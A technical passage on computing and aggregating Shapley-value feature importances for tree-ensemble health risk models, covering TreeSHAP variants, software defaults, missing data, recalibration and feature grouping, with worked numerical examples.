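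Practice has moved toward interventional values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of SHAP's software for tree models use them by default, while analysts who want conditional values can use the R package shapr. Ease of reading may also contribute to this shift. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several variants and found that the clearest was one that draws each unknown feature separately, as if all were independent. This variant also produces the most impossible combinations of feature values, so its clarity does not show that its explanations are sound.

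Health systems usually want to know which features drive a risk model's predictions. Interventional values, calculated in log-odds against the population that the system serves, are the better starting point for this task because they explain the model itself. Conditional values are worth the extra work when the concern is that the model's features may reveal a characteristic it leaves out, such as income.

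## Calculating Shapley values for tree ensembles

The short formula for linear models does not apply to tree ensembles, so the analyst has to use the general Shapley formula, which sums over groups of features. Each added feature doubles the number of groups, from 1,024 for ten features to about a billion for 30. Interventional values take still more computation, because the prediction for each group is an average over the background data. TreeSHAP, an algorithm that Scott Lundberg and colleagues described in papers from 2018 and 2020, gets the same result as the full formula in a time that depends on the size of the trees. One form calculates path-dependent values and another calculates interventional values, and the two can divide the same prediction among the features quite differently.

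### One tree over 100 patients

Suppose a tree first splits 100 patients by prior admission. The 80 patients without a prior admission get a score of 1, whatever their age. The tree then splits the other 20 by age, giving a score of 3 to the 5 patients under 75 and a score of 7 to the 15 aged 75 or over.

| | Under 75 | 75 or over |
|---|---|---|
| No prior admission | 55 patients, score 1 | 25 patients, score 1 |
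| Prior admission | 5 patients, score 3 | 15 patients, score 7 |

The average score is (80 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 15 × 7)/100 = 2. An older patient with a prior admission scores 7, which leaves 5 points to divide between the two features. The three value functions give these expected scores for that patient:

| What is known | Path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
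| Admission only | 6 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Age only | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.25 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When only the admission is known, the path-dependent and conditional calculations both average over the 20 admitted patients, three-quarters of whom are older, and give 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 7 = 6. The interventional calculation uses the ages of all 100 patients, of whom only 40 are older, and gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6.

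When only age is known, the path-dependent and interventional calculations both use the whole population's 20 percent admission rate and get 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2. The conditional calculation uses the rate among the 40 older patients, 15 of whom had an admission, and gets 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 7 = 3.25. For each calculation, averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives a pair of Shapley values that sum to 5.

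| Value function | Admission | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | (4 + 4.8)/2 = 4.4 | (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 |
| Interventional | (2.6 + 4.8)/2 = 3.7 | (0.2 + 2.4)/2 = 1.3 |
| Conditional | (4 + 3.75)/2 = 3.875 | (1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.125 |

The values differ because age and admission are correlated. Of the older patients, 37.5 percent had an admission, against 8 percent of the younger ones. Interventional values do not use this correlation, conditional values use it in both directions, and path-dependent values use it in only one. The age split lies below the admission split, so its branch counts come only from admitted patients, who tend to be old. The counts at the top of the tree come from all patients, so knowing that a patient is old does not change the assumed chance of an admission. The path-dependent method therefore credits admission for its association with old age without crediting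 age for its association with admission. This is why the path-dependent value for admission, 4.4, is higher than both of the others.

### Breaking a tree into leaves

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves that the interventional form of the algorithm is correct, and much of the proof also helps explain the path-dependent form. Laberge and Pequignot treat each leaf as a separate rule that returns the leaf's score if the patient meets every condition on the path to it, and zero otherwise. Each patient meets the conditions of exactly one leaf, so the rules' outputs add up to the tree's output. By additivity, the Shapley values of the rules add up to those of the tree.

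A feature that does not appear on the path to a leaf does not affect that leaf's rule, so its Shapley value for that leaf is zero. Laberge and Pequignot show that leaving such features out does not change the Shapley values of the others. In a model with 700 features and trees six splits deep, each leaf involves at most six features, which form at most 64 subsets, and TreeSHAP avoids listing these subsets.

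### The path-dependent algorithm

The path-dependent form needs only the trained trees, because they store how many training patients took each branch. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the path-dependent value function as a recursion that starts at the top of the tree. If the feature at a split is known, the recursion follows the branch that fits the patient. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results in proportion to the number of training patients in each. It continues until every route ends in a leaf.

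Running this recursion once for each group of features would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP handles all the groups in one pass, using a simple formula for what a leaf $\ell$ contributes when the features in $S$ are known. In the notation of Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, it is

$$v_\ell(S)=R_\ell\prod_{i\in S}q_i$$

Here $R_\ell$ is the leaf's contribution when none of the patient's features are known. It equals the leaf's score multiplied by the share of training patients who take each branch on the path to it. Learning feature $i$ multiplies this contribution by $q_i$. If the patient meets every condition on that feature, the branch becomes certain and $q_i$ is 1 divided by the branch's share. If the patient fails any of those conditions, the patient cannot reach the leaf and $q_i$ is 0. If the feature is not on the path, $q_i$ is 1.

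For the leaf with score 7, the branch shares are 0.2 and 0.75, so $R$ = 7 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.05. The multipliers are 1/0.2 = 5 for admission and 1/0.75 = 4/3 for age, and 1.05 × 5 × 4/3 restores the full score of 7. With two features, the Shapley formula reduces to $R(q_i-1)(1+q_j)/2$, where $j$ is the other feature. Applying it to each leaf gives the path-dependent values again:

| Leaf | $R$ | $q$ for admission | $q$ for age | Credit to admission | Credit to age |
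|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No admission, score 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Admission, under 75, score 3 | 0.15 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Admission, 75 or over, score 7 | 1.05 | 5 | 4/3 | 4.90 | 1.05 |
| Total | 2.00 | | | 4.40 | 0.60 |

On longer paths, TreeSHAP uses the fact that a group's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. The algorithm therefore needs only the total of the multiplier products for each group size, not the product for every group. When the path reaches a new feature with multiplier $q$, the new total for size $k$ is the old total for size $k$ plus $q$ times the old total for size $k-1$. A path with ten features thus requires 11 totals, one for each size from 0 to 10, instead of 1,024 products. At the leaf, the algorithm removes each feature in turn and weights the remaining totals. If a feature occurs twice on a path, one combined multiplier replaces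 the earlier one.

The running time is $O(MTLD^2)$, where $M$ is the number of patients to explain, $T$ the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the depth of the tree. $D$ is squared because each leaf has up to $D$ features and each feature needs about $D$ steps. The running time does not depend on the number of features in the dataset. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, the product is about 1.2 million per patient, which a computer handles in a fraction of a second.

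### The interventional algorithm

The interventional form compares the patient with one background patient at a time and averages the results. As Laberge and Pequignot describe it, the algorithm takes both patients down the tree together and keeps two lists of features. List X holds features whose value has to come from the patient being explained, and list Z holds features whose value has to come from the background patient. There are three cases at each split:

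1. The two patients take the same branch. The algorithm follows it and leaves the lists alone.
2. The patients part at a feature that is on neither list. The algorithm explores both branches, adding the feature to list X on the explained patient's side and to list Z on the background patient's side.
3. The patients part at a feature that is already on a list. The algorithm follows only the patient to whom that list belongs, because one feature cannot take its value from both.

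Suppose the algorithm arrives at a leaf with score $s$, with $a$ features on list X and $b$ on list Z. A mixture of the two patients reaches this leaf only if all the X features come from the explained patient and all the Z features from the background patient. Each X feature therefore makes a difference to just one group, the one that contains all the other X features and no Z feature. Each Z feature also makes a difference to just one group, by taking the mixture away from the leaf. The sum over groups shrinks to one term per feature:

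$$\text{each feature on X gains } \frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,s \qquad\qquad \text{each feature on Z loses } \frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,s$$

Take a background patient under 75 with no admission. At the leaf with score 7, both features are on list X and each gains 3.5. At the leaf with score 3, admission is on list X and gains 1.5, while age is on list Z and loses 1.5. At the leaf with score 1, admission is on list Z and loses 1. Admission gets 4 in total and age gets 2, which accounts for the difference between 7 and 1. The 100 background patients fall into four types:

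| Background patient | Number | Admission | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75, no admission | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| 75 or over, no admission | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Under 75, prior admission | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 75 or over, prior admission | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 3.7 | 1.3 |

As with the linear model, age would get nothing if the background contained only older patients.

Filom and colleagues give the running time as $O(TLB)$ per patient, where $B$ is the number of background patients. This removes the squared depth term, but the algorithm has to repeat the comparison for every background patient. With the same 500 trees and 1,000 background patients, the product is 32 million, nearly 30 times the figure for path-dependent values. The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random background rows, which is a compromise between time and accuracy.

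### Same predictions, different path-dependent values

The 100-patient tree splits on admission first. A tree that splits on age first and then splits both age groups by admission can make the same predictions, but its branch counts differ. When only age is known, the path-dependent calculation on this second tree averages over the 40 older patients and gets 3.25. When only admission is known, it weights the two age groups by their shares of all 100 patients and gets 4.6. For the older patient with an admission, the path-dependent value for admission falls from 4.4 to 3.175, and the value for age roughly triples, from 0.6 to 1.825. The interventional and conditional values stay the same because they depend only on the predictions and the data.

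Filom and colleagues constructed two trees that compute the same function of two features but split on them in opposite orders. In a region that holds 27 percent of the data, the features' path-dependent values are about −0.49 and −0.25 for the first tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 for the second, so the top feature depends on which tree the analyst has. Small changes in the data could produce either tree, because their first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria.

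*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) traces the problem to an assumption that features are independent. At a split on an unknown feature, TreeSHAP uses the overall share of patients in each branch, regardless of the patient's known features. A true conditional value requires the share among patients with the same known features. For an older patient at the top split of the 100-patient tree, that share is 37.5 percent, but TreeSHAP uses 20 percent. Zhou and colleagues estimate the conditional shares by fitting a small prediction model at each split. This is practical for the single shallow tree they use to imitate a complex model, but it would take a lot of computation for hundreds of boosted trees.

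More training data does not remove the discrepancy. Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent values do not in general converge to either interventional or conditional values, although they agree with interventional values when the features are independent. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) nevertheless use the path-dependent value function as a convenient approximation of the conditional one, because interventional calculations feed unrealistic inputs to the model. The 100-patient tree gives reason for caution about this approximation, because when only age is known, the path-dependent expected score is as far from the conditional score as the interventional score is.

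The trees in an ensemble split on features in different orders, so some of these distortions may cancel out. This isn't guaranteed, especially since boosted trees often split on the same strong feature near the top.

### From one tree to an ensemble

Shapley values are additive, so a feature's value in a boosted ensemble is the sum of its values in the individual trees. Suppose a second tree splits only on emergency visits and gives the older patient a score of 2, against an average of 1.2. The two-tree ensemble then predicts 9 against a baseline of 3.2, and the interventional Shapley values divide the difference of 5.8 into 3.7 for admission, 1.3 for age and 0.8 for emergency visits. A random forest averages its trees' predictions, so the analyst averages their Shapley values too.

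A feature's Shapley values can have opposite signs in different trees, so the analyst has to add them up for each patient before taking absolute values. If a feature gets +2 from one tree and −2 from another, its net contribution to that patient's prediction is zero.

Additivity holds on the scale on which the trees' outputs are added, which is normally log-odds for a boosted classifier. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuadraSHAP* that calculating exact Shapley values on the probability scale is intractable in general, even for logistic regression. SHAP can explain probabilities from tree ensembles, but only with interventional values. By default, SHAP's values add up to log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, but to probabilities for scikit-learn's random forest classifier. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the sizes of values from a random forest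 and a boosted model without checking the scale.

### What the software does by default

SHAP's tree explainer can handle unknown features using the "interventional", "tree_path_dependent" or "auto" setting. Since version 0.47 the default has been "auto", which gives interventional values if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent values if not. The common description of interventional values as SHAP's default is therefore correct only when background data are supplied. If a report's only description of the method is "we used TreeSHAP", readers cannot tell which kind of values it contains.

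XGBoost has its own function for calculating path-dependent Shapley values. Wettenstein and colleagues note that SHAP's explainer calls this function whenever it needs path-dependent values for an XGBoost model. The two packages should therefore agree on these values. The Python package shapiq, which also calculates interactions between features, returns path-dependent values by default.

SHAP and XGBoost also offer approximate values. SHAP's approximation uses only one order of the features, the order in which they appear on the patient's path. In the 100-patient tree, the average score rises from 2 to 6 at the admission split and from 6 to 7 at the age split, so admission gets 4 and age gets 1. The total is still 5, so checking the sum will not reveal that the values are approximate. According to SHAP's documentation, this method gives too much weight to splits low in the tree. Here it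 raises the path-dependent credit for age from 0.6 to 1. The exact algorithms are now fast enough that the approximation is unnecessary for most health models.

Checking that the baseline and the Shapley values add up to the model's output can catch some errors, and SHAP does this automatically for the raw output. A mismatch may mean that the analyst compared log-odds with probabilities, or that the rows were in a different order for the predictions than for the Shapley values.

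### Missing values

Tree libraries can accept a row with missing values without filling them in first. During training, XGBoost learns which branch patients with a missing value should take at each split, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The H2O library does the same, and if the training data had no missing values at a split, H2O sends later patients with a missing value down the branch that most training patients took, according to its page *Missing Values*.

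A missing value in a patient's record is different from an unknown feature in the Shapley calculation. When a feature is unknown, TreeSHAP averages over its possible values. When the feature is known and the record is blank, the blank counts as the patient's value and leads down the default branch. Suppose that the 100-patient tree sends patients of unrecorded age to the older branch. A patient with a prior admission and no recorded age would score 7 and get a path-dependent value of 0.6 for age, exactly like an 80-year-old. Age is rarely missing from administrative data, but laboratory results often are. A large Shapley value for a laboratory feature may then come from patients who never had the test. (What a missing test reveals about a patient's care is a separate question.)

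Interventional calculations also copy blanks in the opposite direction. If half of the background patients have no result for a test, half of the comparisons are between the patient's result and the default branch, rather than another result. Plotting patients with and without a result separately shows this effect.

Analysts need to take particular care to distinguish blanks from zeros in claims data, because they often store wide tables of counts in a sparse format that records only the non-zero entries. By default, LightGBM treats the unrecorded entries as zeros, according to its *Advanced Topics*. One setting makes the library treat them as missing, but it does the same to every true zero. Under the default, an unrecorded prescription count for a 50-year-old in Ontario would become a zero, even if the province simply did not cover the drugs. The analyst has to mark such counts as missing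 before training.

### Undersampled training data and recalibration

Many outcomes in health records are rare, so analysts sometimes train on all the patients with the outcome and only a fraction of the rest. This undersampling raises the predicted risks, so analysts usually recalibrate them to match the real population. By default, SHAP's tree explainer explains the trees' raw output, before recalibration. Whether this matters depends on the type of recalibration.

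If the analyst keeps every patient with the outcome but only one in 100 of those without it, the odds in the training data are 100 times too high and the log-odds are 4.6 too high. The simplest correction subtracts 4.6 from every predicted log-odds, which lowers the baseline by 4.6 and does not change the Shapley values. Platt scaling, another common method, multiplies the log-odds by a fitted slope and adds a constant. A slope of 0.8 shrinks all the Shapley values by a fifth without changing their ranking, so the analyst should multiply the values by the slope before reporting them.

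A third method, isotonic regression, recalibrates the predictions with a rising step function. Two patients with different raw scores can then receive the same recalibrated risk, and no single factor converts the Shapley values to the new scale. The analyst can either state that the values explain the model before recalibration or apply a slower, general-purpose explainer to the trees and the recalibration together.

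Undersampling also distorts path-dependent values, because their branch shares come from the training data. Suppose the sampling removes 60 of the 80 patients without a prior admission, most of whom did not have the outcome, and the leaf scores stay the same. Half of the remaining 40 patients then have a prior admission. The average score rises to 3.5, and the path-dependent values for the older patient become 2.75 for admission and 0.75 for age. Age's share of the total rises from 12 to 21 percent. Recalibration cannot undo this because it adjusts the predictions and leaves the branch shares unchanged.

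Interventional values with the original 100 patients as background are still 3.7 and 1.3. An analyst who undersamples should therefore draw the background data from the full population, not from the training sample. Another solution is the R package treeshap, which counts how many patients in a reference dataset reach each node and lets the user set that dataset (ModelOriented, *Compute SHAP Values for Your Tree-Based Models Using the 'TreeSHAP' Algorithm*). Using data from the full population gives path-dependent values for that population, although they still depend on the order of the splits.

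### Faster exact methods

TreeSHAP's running time grows with the square of tree depth, and several algorithms reduce this. Fast TreeSHAP v2 and Woodelf make the time proportional to depth, but they need a preparatory step that grows exponentially with depth, so they suit shallow trees. Linear TreeSHAP avoids that step by treating the totals for each group size as the coefficients of a polynomial, but it is prone to rounding error. Li and colleagues found that its errors were up to 10¹⁵ times larger than those of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap, which is equally fast.

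TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP replace the sum over groups with an integral. Imagine that each of the other features is known with probability $p$, independently. The expected effect of learning feature $i$ is then easy to write for one leaf, and averaging it over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=R_\ell\,(q_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p+p\,q_j)\,dp$$

For admission at the leaf with score 7, this is 1.05 × 4 times the integral of 1 + $p$/3, which is 7/6, giving 4.9 as before. The function under the integral is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can compute the integral exactly from the function's values at a few well-chosen points. Eight points are enough for any path with up to 16 different features. On deeper trees, Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points still reduced the error to the rounding level of single-precision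 numbers. The original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32.

In tests on 12 XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. For a model with 1,000 trees up to 16 splits deep, the time to explain 1,000 rows fell from 29 seconds to 7.7. For a small model of depth 6 on the same data, both methods took about 0.003 seconds. Speedups were larger for interactions between pairs of features, ranging from 3.8 to 58 times. According to the release notes *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, XGBoost has adopted the new method, so users of recent versions get it without changing their code.

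These improvements speed up the calculation of path-dependent values, which can still differ between trees that make the same predictions. For interventional values, Filom and colleagues derived a shortcut that works with CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees use the same split across each whole level. The leaves of such a tree form a regular grid, and the interventional formula uses the stored share of training patients in each leaf instead of a separate background sample. The analyst can calculate the values for every leaf once, save them in a table and look up each patient afterwards. The whole training set effectively serves as the background, so this method is unsuitable for a model trained on undersampled data.

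Mohammadi and colleagues extend the integral approach to interventional values and to other types of model, including the Cox models common in survival analysis. Their method, QuadraSHAP, lets the user set a maximum error and then calculates how many integration points are needed. With 30 background patients and a Cox model of 396,065 features, setting the maximum error to one millionth cut the time per patient from 311 seconds to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers only the error from numerical integration. Using 30 patients to represent a population introduces further error, which in health data is likely to be far larger than one millionth.

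## Turning patient-level values into a feature ranking

Explaining a model with 700 features for 100,000 patients produces 70 million Shapley values. A ranking has to reduce them to one number per feature, and researchers usually do this by ignoring the signs and averaging:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

The mean absolute Shapley value of feature $j$ is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$, where $\phi_{ij}$ is the feature's Shapley value for patient $i$ and $n$ is the number of patients. It measures how far the feature moves a prediction, up or down, on average. Shapley's axioms justify how each prediction is divided among the features, but not the averaging across patients. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) note in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this popular step had no theoretical guarantees.

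### The mean absolute value and its alternatives

The 100-patient tree from the previous section has four types of patient. With all 100 patients as the background, their interventional values are:

| Patients | Number | Admission | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75, no admission | 55 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 75 or over, no admission | 25 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Under 75, prior admission | 5 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| 75 or over, prior admission | 15 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
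| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1.32 | 0.44 |
| Largest absolute value | | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Share of the total | | 75% | 25% |

The signed mean is zero for both features, as it is for every feature in any model when the same patients serve as the background and as the sample to explain. An interventional value is an average of comparisons between pairs of patients, and across the whole sample the comparison of patient A with patient B cancels the comparison of B with A. The signed mean is useful only when the two groups differ, for example when the analyst compares high-risk patients with the whole population.

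The mean absolute value avoids this cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. A reader who sees only 0.44 cannot tell that being under 75 lowers the score of admitted patients by 1.1, or that being older barely matters without an admission. The largest absolute value shows how far a feature can move a prediction, but it depends on a single patient and tends to grow as the sample grows.

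A percentage share divides each mean absolute value by the total over all features. Admission's 75 percent is a share of the total movement, including movements in opposite directions that cancel within a patient. It is easy to misread as 75 percent of the risk or of the model's accuracy. Shares also don't show how much the model's predictions vary, because they add up to 100 percent even for a model that barely separates high-risk from low-risk patients.

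Some researchers add up the absolute values without dividing by the number of patients, as Twick, Zahavi and colleagues (2022) did in *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*. This gives the same ranking as averaging, but the totals depend on the sample size, so they aren't comparable between studies of different sizes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature may not be safe to drop even if its Shapley values are all exactly zero. They construct a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. One feature's interventional value is zero at every point on the ring, although the function depends on that feature. This can happen because the calculation also uses combinations of values that lie off the ring, where the function can take values that cancel the effect. Their remedy is to shuffle each column separately before calculating and averaging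 the values. They prove that a small average on the shuffled data does justify dropping the feature. Because the shuffled rows include impossible combinations of visit counts, this procedure is a poor basis for the ranking itself, but it suits a check on features that the analyst wants to remove.

### Strength and frequency

For a yes-or-no feature in a linear model, the mean absolute value has a simple formula. Let $\beta$ be the coefficient and $p$ the proportion of patients who have the feature, which is also its mean. Patients with the feature have a Shapley value of $\beta(1-p)$, and patients without it have $-\beta p$. Weighting the two sizes by the number of patients gives

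$$I=p\cdot|\beta|(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot|\beta|p=2p(1-p)|\beta|$$

In a hypothetical model, a diagnosis found in 1 percent of patients has a coefficient of 2, which multiplies the odds of the outcome by 7.4. A condition found in 40 percent of patients has a coefficient of 0.3, which multiplies the odds by 1.35.

| | Rare diagnosis | Common condition |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 0.3 |
| Proportion of patients | 0.01 | 0.4 |
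| Value for patients who have it | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| Value for patients who don't | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.040 | 0.144 |

The common condition ranks well above the diagnosis, although the diagnosis moves the predictions of affected patients 11 times as far. To reach 0.144 at a prevalence of 1 percent, the diagnosis would need a coefficient of about 7.3, which would multiply the odds by more than 1,400. A serious but rare disease therefore has almost no chance of ranking high.

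The two terms in the formula are equal, so half of each mean absolute value comes from patients who do not have the feature. For the diagnosis, half of the 0.040 comes from large increases for the few patients who have it, and the other half comes from tiny reductions for everyone else.

For numerical features, the spread of the values matters instead of prevalence. In a linear model, the mean absolute value is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. For a normally distributed feature, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations. In the hospital admission model used earlier, age has a coefficient of 0.05. If its standard deviation is 15 years and its distribution is roughly normal, its mean absolute value is 0.60. Prior admission, with a coefficient of 0.8 and a prevalence of 15 percent, has a mean absolute value of 0.20. Age ranks higher partly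 because ages in the population vary widely.

This mixture of strength and frequency can suit a service planner, since a common feature affects more predictions. It is much less useful to a clinician looking for the patients at greatest risk. Reporting each yes-or-no feature's prevalence and its average Shapley value among patients who have it would serve both.

A beeswarm plot shows the same information graphically. Each patient is a dot, positioned by the feature's Shapley value and colored by the feature's own value, and dots pile up where many patients have similar Shapley values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares this plot with a bar chart of the average size of the Shapley values for a model of mortality. Many medical tests had modest averages but long tails to the right, because an abnormal result greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. They had no matching tails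 to the left, presumably because a single test result can indicate great danger but rarely guarantees unusually good health.

### Which patients to average over

The ranking depends on which patients are explained, a separate choice from the background patients. Held-out patients show how the model behaves in use better than training patients do, because a flexible model partly memorizes its training records. Features that helped it memorize those records may move the training patients' predictions more than they would move a new patient's. In *GRASP*, a method for selecting features to predict death, Luo, Li and Cao (2026) train a boosted tree model on one part of a health survey and calculate the mean absolute Shapley values on another.

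When some patients have several rows, absolute Shapley values can be averaged over rows, to summarize the model's predictions, or over patients, to summarize the people those predictions are about. Suppose one patient has four rows, each with an absolute value of 0.8 for prior admissions, and three other patients have one row each with a value of 0.1. The average over the seven rows is 0.50. Averaging within each patient first, then over the four patients, gives 0.275. In a table with one row per hospital stay, frequently admitted patients have the most rows, so averaging over rows can raise the rank of features connected with frequent admission.

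The difference is often small. The Ontario test set has an average of 3.9 instances per patient and a maximum of four, so nearly every patient has the same weight. Twick and colleagues used data on 4,004 operations on 3,440 patients. They put all of a patient's operations in either the training set or the test set, which an analyst should do in any case so that no test patient also appears in the training data.

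Planners may care only about the patients at highest risk, and restricting the sample to them can reverse the feature ranking. Suppose 20 percent of these patients have the rare diagnosis from the earlier example and 60 percent have the common condition.

| Patients explained | Background patients | Rare diagnosis | Common condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 0.040 | 0.144 |
| High-risk group | Everyone | 0.412 | 0.156 |
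| High-risk group | High-risk group | 0.640 | 0.144 |

With everyone as the background, the values explain how the high-risk patients differ from the population. The signed mean is informative here, at 2 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.38 for the diagnosis and 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06 for the condition. Over all features, the signed means add up to the difference between the group's average log-odds and the population's. With the high-risk group as its own background, the values explain why some members have higher predictions than others.

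An artificially balanced sample has a similar effect. If removing most patients without the outcome raises the prevalence of the diagnosis from 1 to 10 percent, and the same sample also serves as the background, the mean absolute Shapley value of the diagnosis rises from 0.040 to 0.36 even though the model is unchanged. A ranking meant to describe a population needs to be computed on a random sample of that population.

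The sample also has to be large enough for rare features. A random sample of 1,000 patients will contain about ten with the diagnosis, but could plausibly contain four or sixteen. With the background fixed at the full population, the mean absolute Shapley value would be 0.028 with four such patients and 0.051 with sixteen. Tree explanations are fast to compute, so there is seldom a reason to sample only 1,000 patients.

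### Grouping related columns

When Shapley values are split among overlapping columns, such as monthly, quarterly and yearly visit counts, each column may rank low even if visits strongly affect the predictions. Suppose three visit counts each add 0.1 to the predicted log-odds for frequent visitors and subtract 0.1 for everyone else. Each count ranks below a feature with a mean absolute value of 0.2, but the three combined rank above it because they move every prediction by 0.3.

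The analyst has to add the values before taking absolute values, because columns in a group can also work against each other. A model that responds to recent changes in use might produce these values:

| | Visits last month | Visits last year | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Patient B | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adding the two columns' mean absolute values gives 0.9, while adding the values within each patient before taking the mean absolute value gives 0.1. The second figure is the net effect of visit history on the predictions. The first figure is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the two columns' values have opposite signs for any patient. The net figure doesn't show that the model relies heavily on both columns, so its predictions could change a lot if one became unavailable. Both figures are worth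 reporting when they are far apart.

GRASP instead averages the mean absolute values within a group, which would give 0.45 here. This lowers the scores of large groups. A group with one column at 0.6 and five at zero would score only 0.1, less than a single column at 0.2. Luo and colleagues use the score for a different purpose, to set each group's penalty in a later regression. Their method kept 23 features on average, against 44 for a Lasso and 43 for selection by Shapley values alone, with broadly similar predictive performance. This supports using the score to select features, but it doesn't show that the score measures how much a group affects predictions.

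Another approach treats the whole group as a single player in the Shapley calculation, so that all its columns become known at once. This can give a different result from adding the columns' values. Suppose a model adds 6 points only for patients who have high monthly visits, high yearly visits and old age, and knowing only one or two of these changes nothing. With three separate players, each gets 2 points, so visits get 4 in total because they occupy two columns, and age gets 2. With visits as one player, visits and age get 3 points each.

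Treating a group as one player also solves the problem of duplicated columns under conditional values. In the earlier readmission example, copying the admission column reduced the combined credit for admission from 9 points to 8. If the two columns form one player, the credit returns to 9.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the two methods agree for conditional values if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. For interventional values, the model only needs to be such a sum, so the methods always agree for a linear model explained in log-odds. In simulations with linear models and conditional values, the gap between the methods grew as the correlation between groups increased. Interactions between pairs of features in different groups made little difference, as expected, because both methods split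 such an interaction in half. Some of the paper's nonlinear models showed large gaps even with independent features, which is puzzling because those models also contained only pairwise interactions. Sampling error in the estimated averages may be responsible.

Grouping also saves computation, because the number of terms in the Shapley formula grows with the number of players. Combining 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. The saving matters most for conditional values, which have no equivalent of TreeSHAP's shortcuts. The R package shapr supports grouping.

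A categorical variable such as insurance type is a natural group, because many models need it split into yes-or-no columns, one per category. Analysts commonly add up the columns' Shapley values. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) shows that for conditional values this sum generally differs from the value of the original variable. In the paper's example, with one three-category variable and three numerical ones, the sum often had the wrong sign, and the values of the numerical variables changed too. Treating the columns as one player gave the correct values for all the variables.

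For interventional Shapley values from a tree ensemble, adding the columns' values within each patient is a reasonable default, because standard software already computes them. The single-player method is better for conditional values, or when groups differ greatly in size and the trees are deep enough to contain interactions among many columns.

The choice of groups is partly a matter of judgment. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on one another, and see no gold standard. To explain a car insurance model, they sorted its 23 features into three groups covering personal information, driving record and the car. Groups based on meaning are easier to explain to a health service, but a "diagnoses" group with 200 columns will probably outrank age because it contains so many features. Fixing the groups before looking at the ranking prevents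 an analyst from choosing the grouping that gives the most appealing result.

### Grouping diagnosis codes

Diagnosis codes show the effect of prevalence especially clearly. Suppose ten related codes each have a coefficient of 2, each occurs in 1 percent of patients, and no patient has more than one. Each code then has a mean absolute value of 0.040. A single column for "any of these codes" has a prevalence of 10 percent and a mean absolute value of 0.36. Adding the ten codes' values within each patient before taking the mean absolute value also gives 0.36. A disease that the coding system splits into many codes can therefore rank low when the codes are listed separately, even if it would rank first as a group.

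Analysts can also group the codes before training, which produces a different model. Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026), in *xMICD*, compared several ways to represent diagnosis codes. One used a yes-or-no column for each code, and another used the 553 disease categories of the US CCSR system. Their method, xMICD, replaces the yes-or-no entries with scores for how closely a patient's codes resemble each of a set of reference diagnoses. It measures resemblance using numerical representations of the codes, which are learned from the codes' text descriptions.

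One study trained boosted tree models to predict death in intensive care and compared the Shapley summary plots for different ways of representing diagnoses. With separate codes, the top features included specific entries for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest and acute kidney failure, and the Shapley values were spread across many columns for rare codes. With CCSR categories, the top features were instead broader groups of respiratory disorders, infections and circulatory conditions. The ranking stayed broadly similar when xMICD scored how closely a patient's diagnoses resembled those same categories, with respiratory failure, sepsis and kidney failure still near the top. Some categories changed rank because a diagnosis now also raised the patient's scores for related categories.

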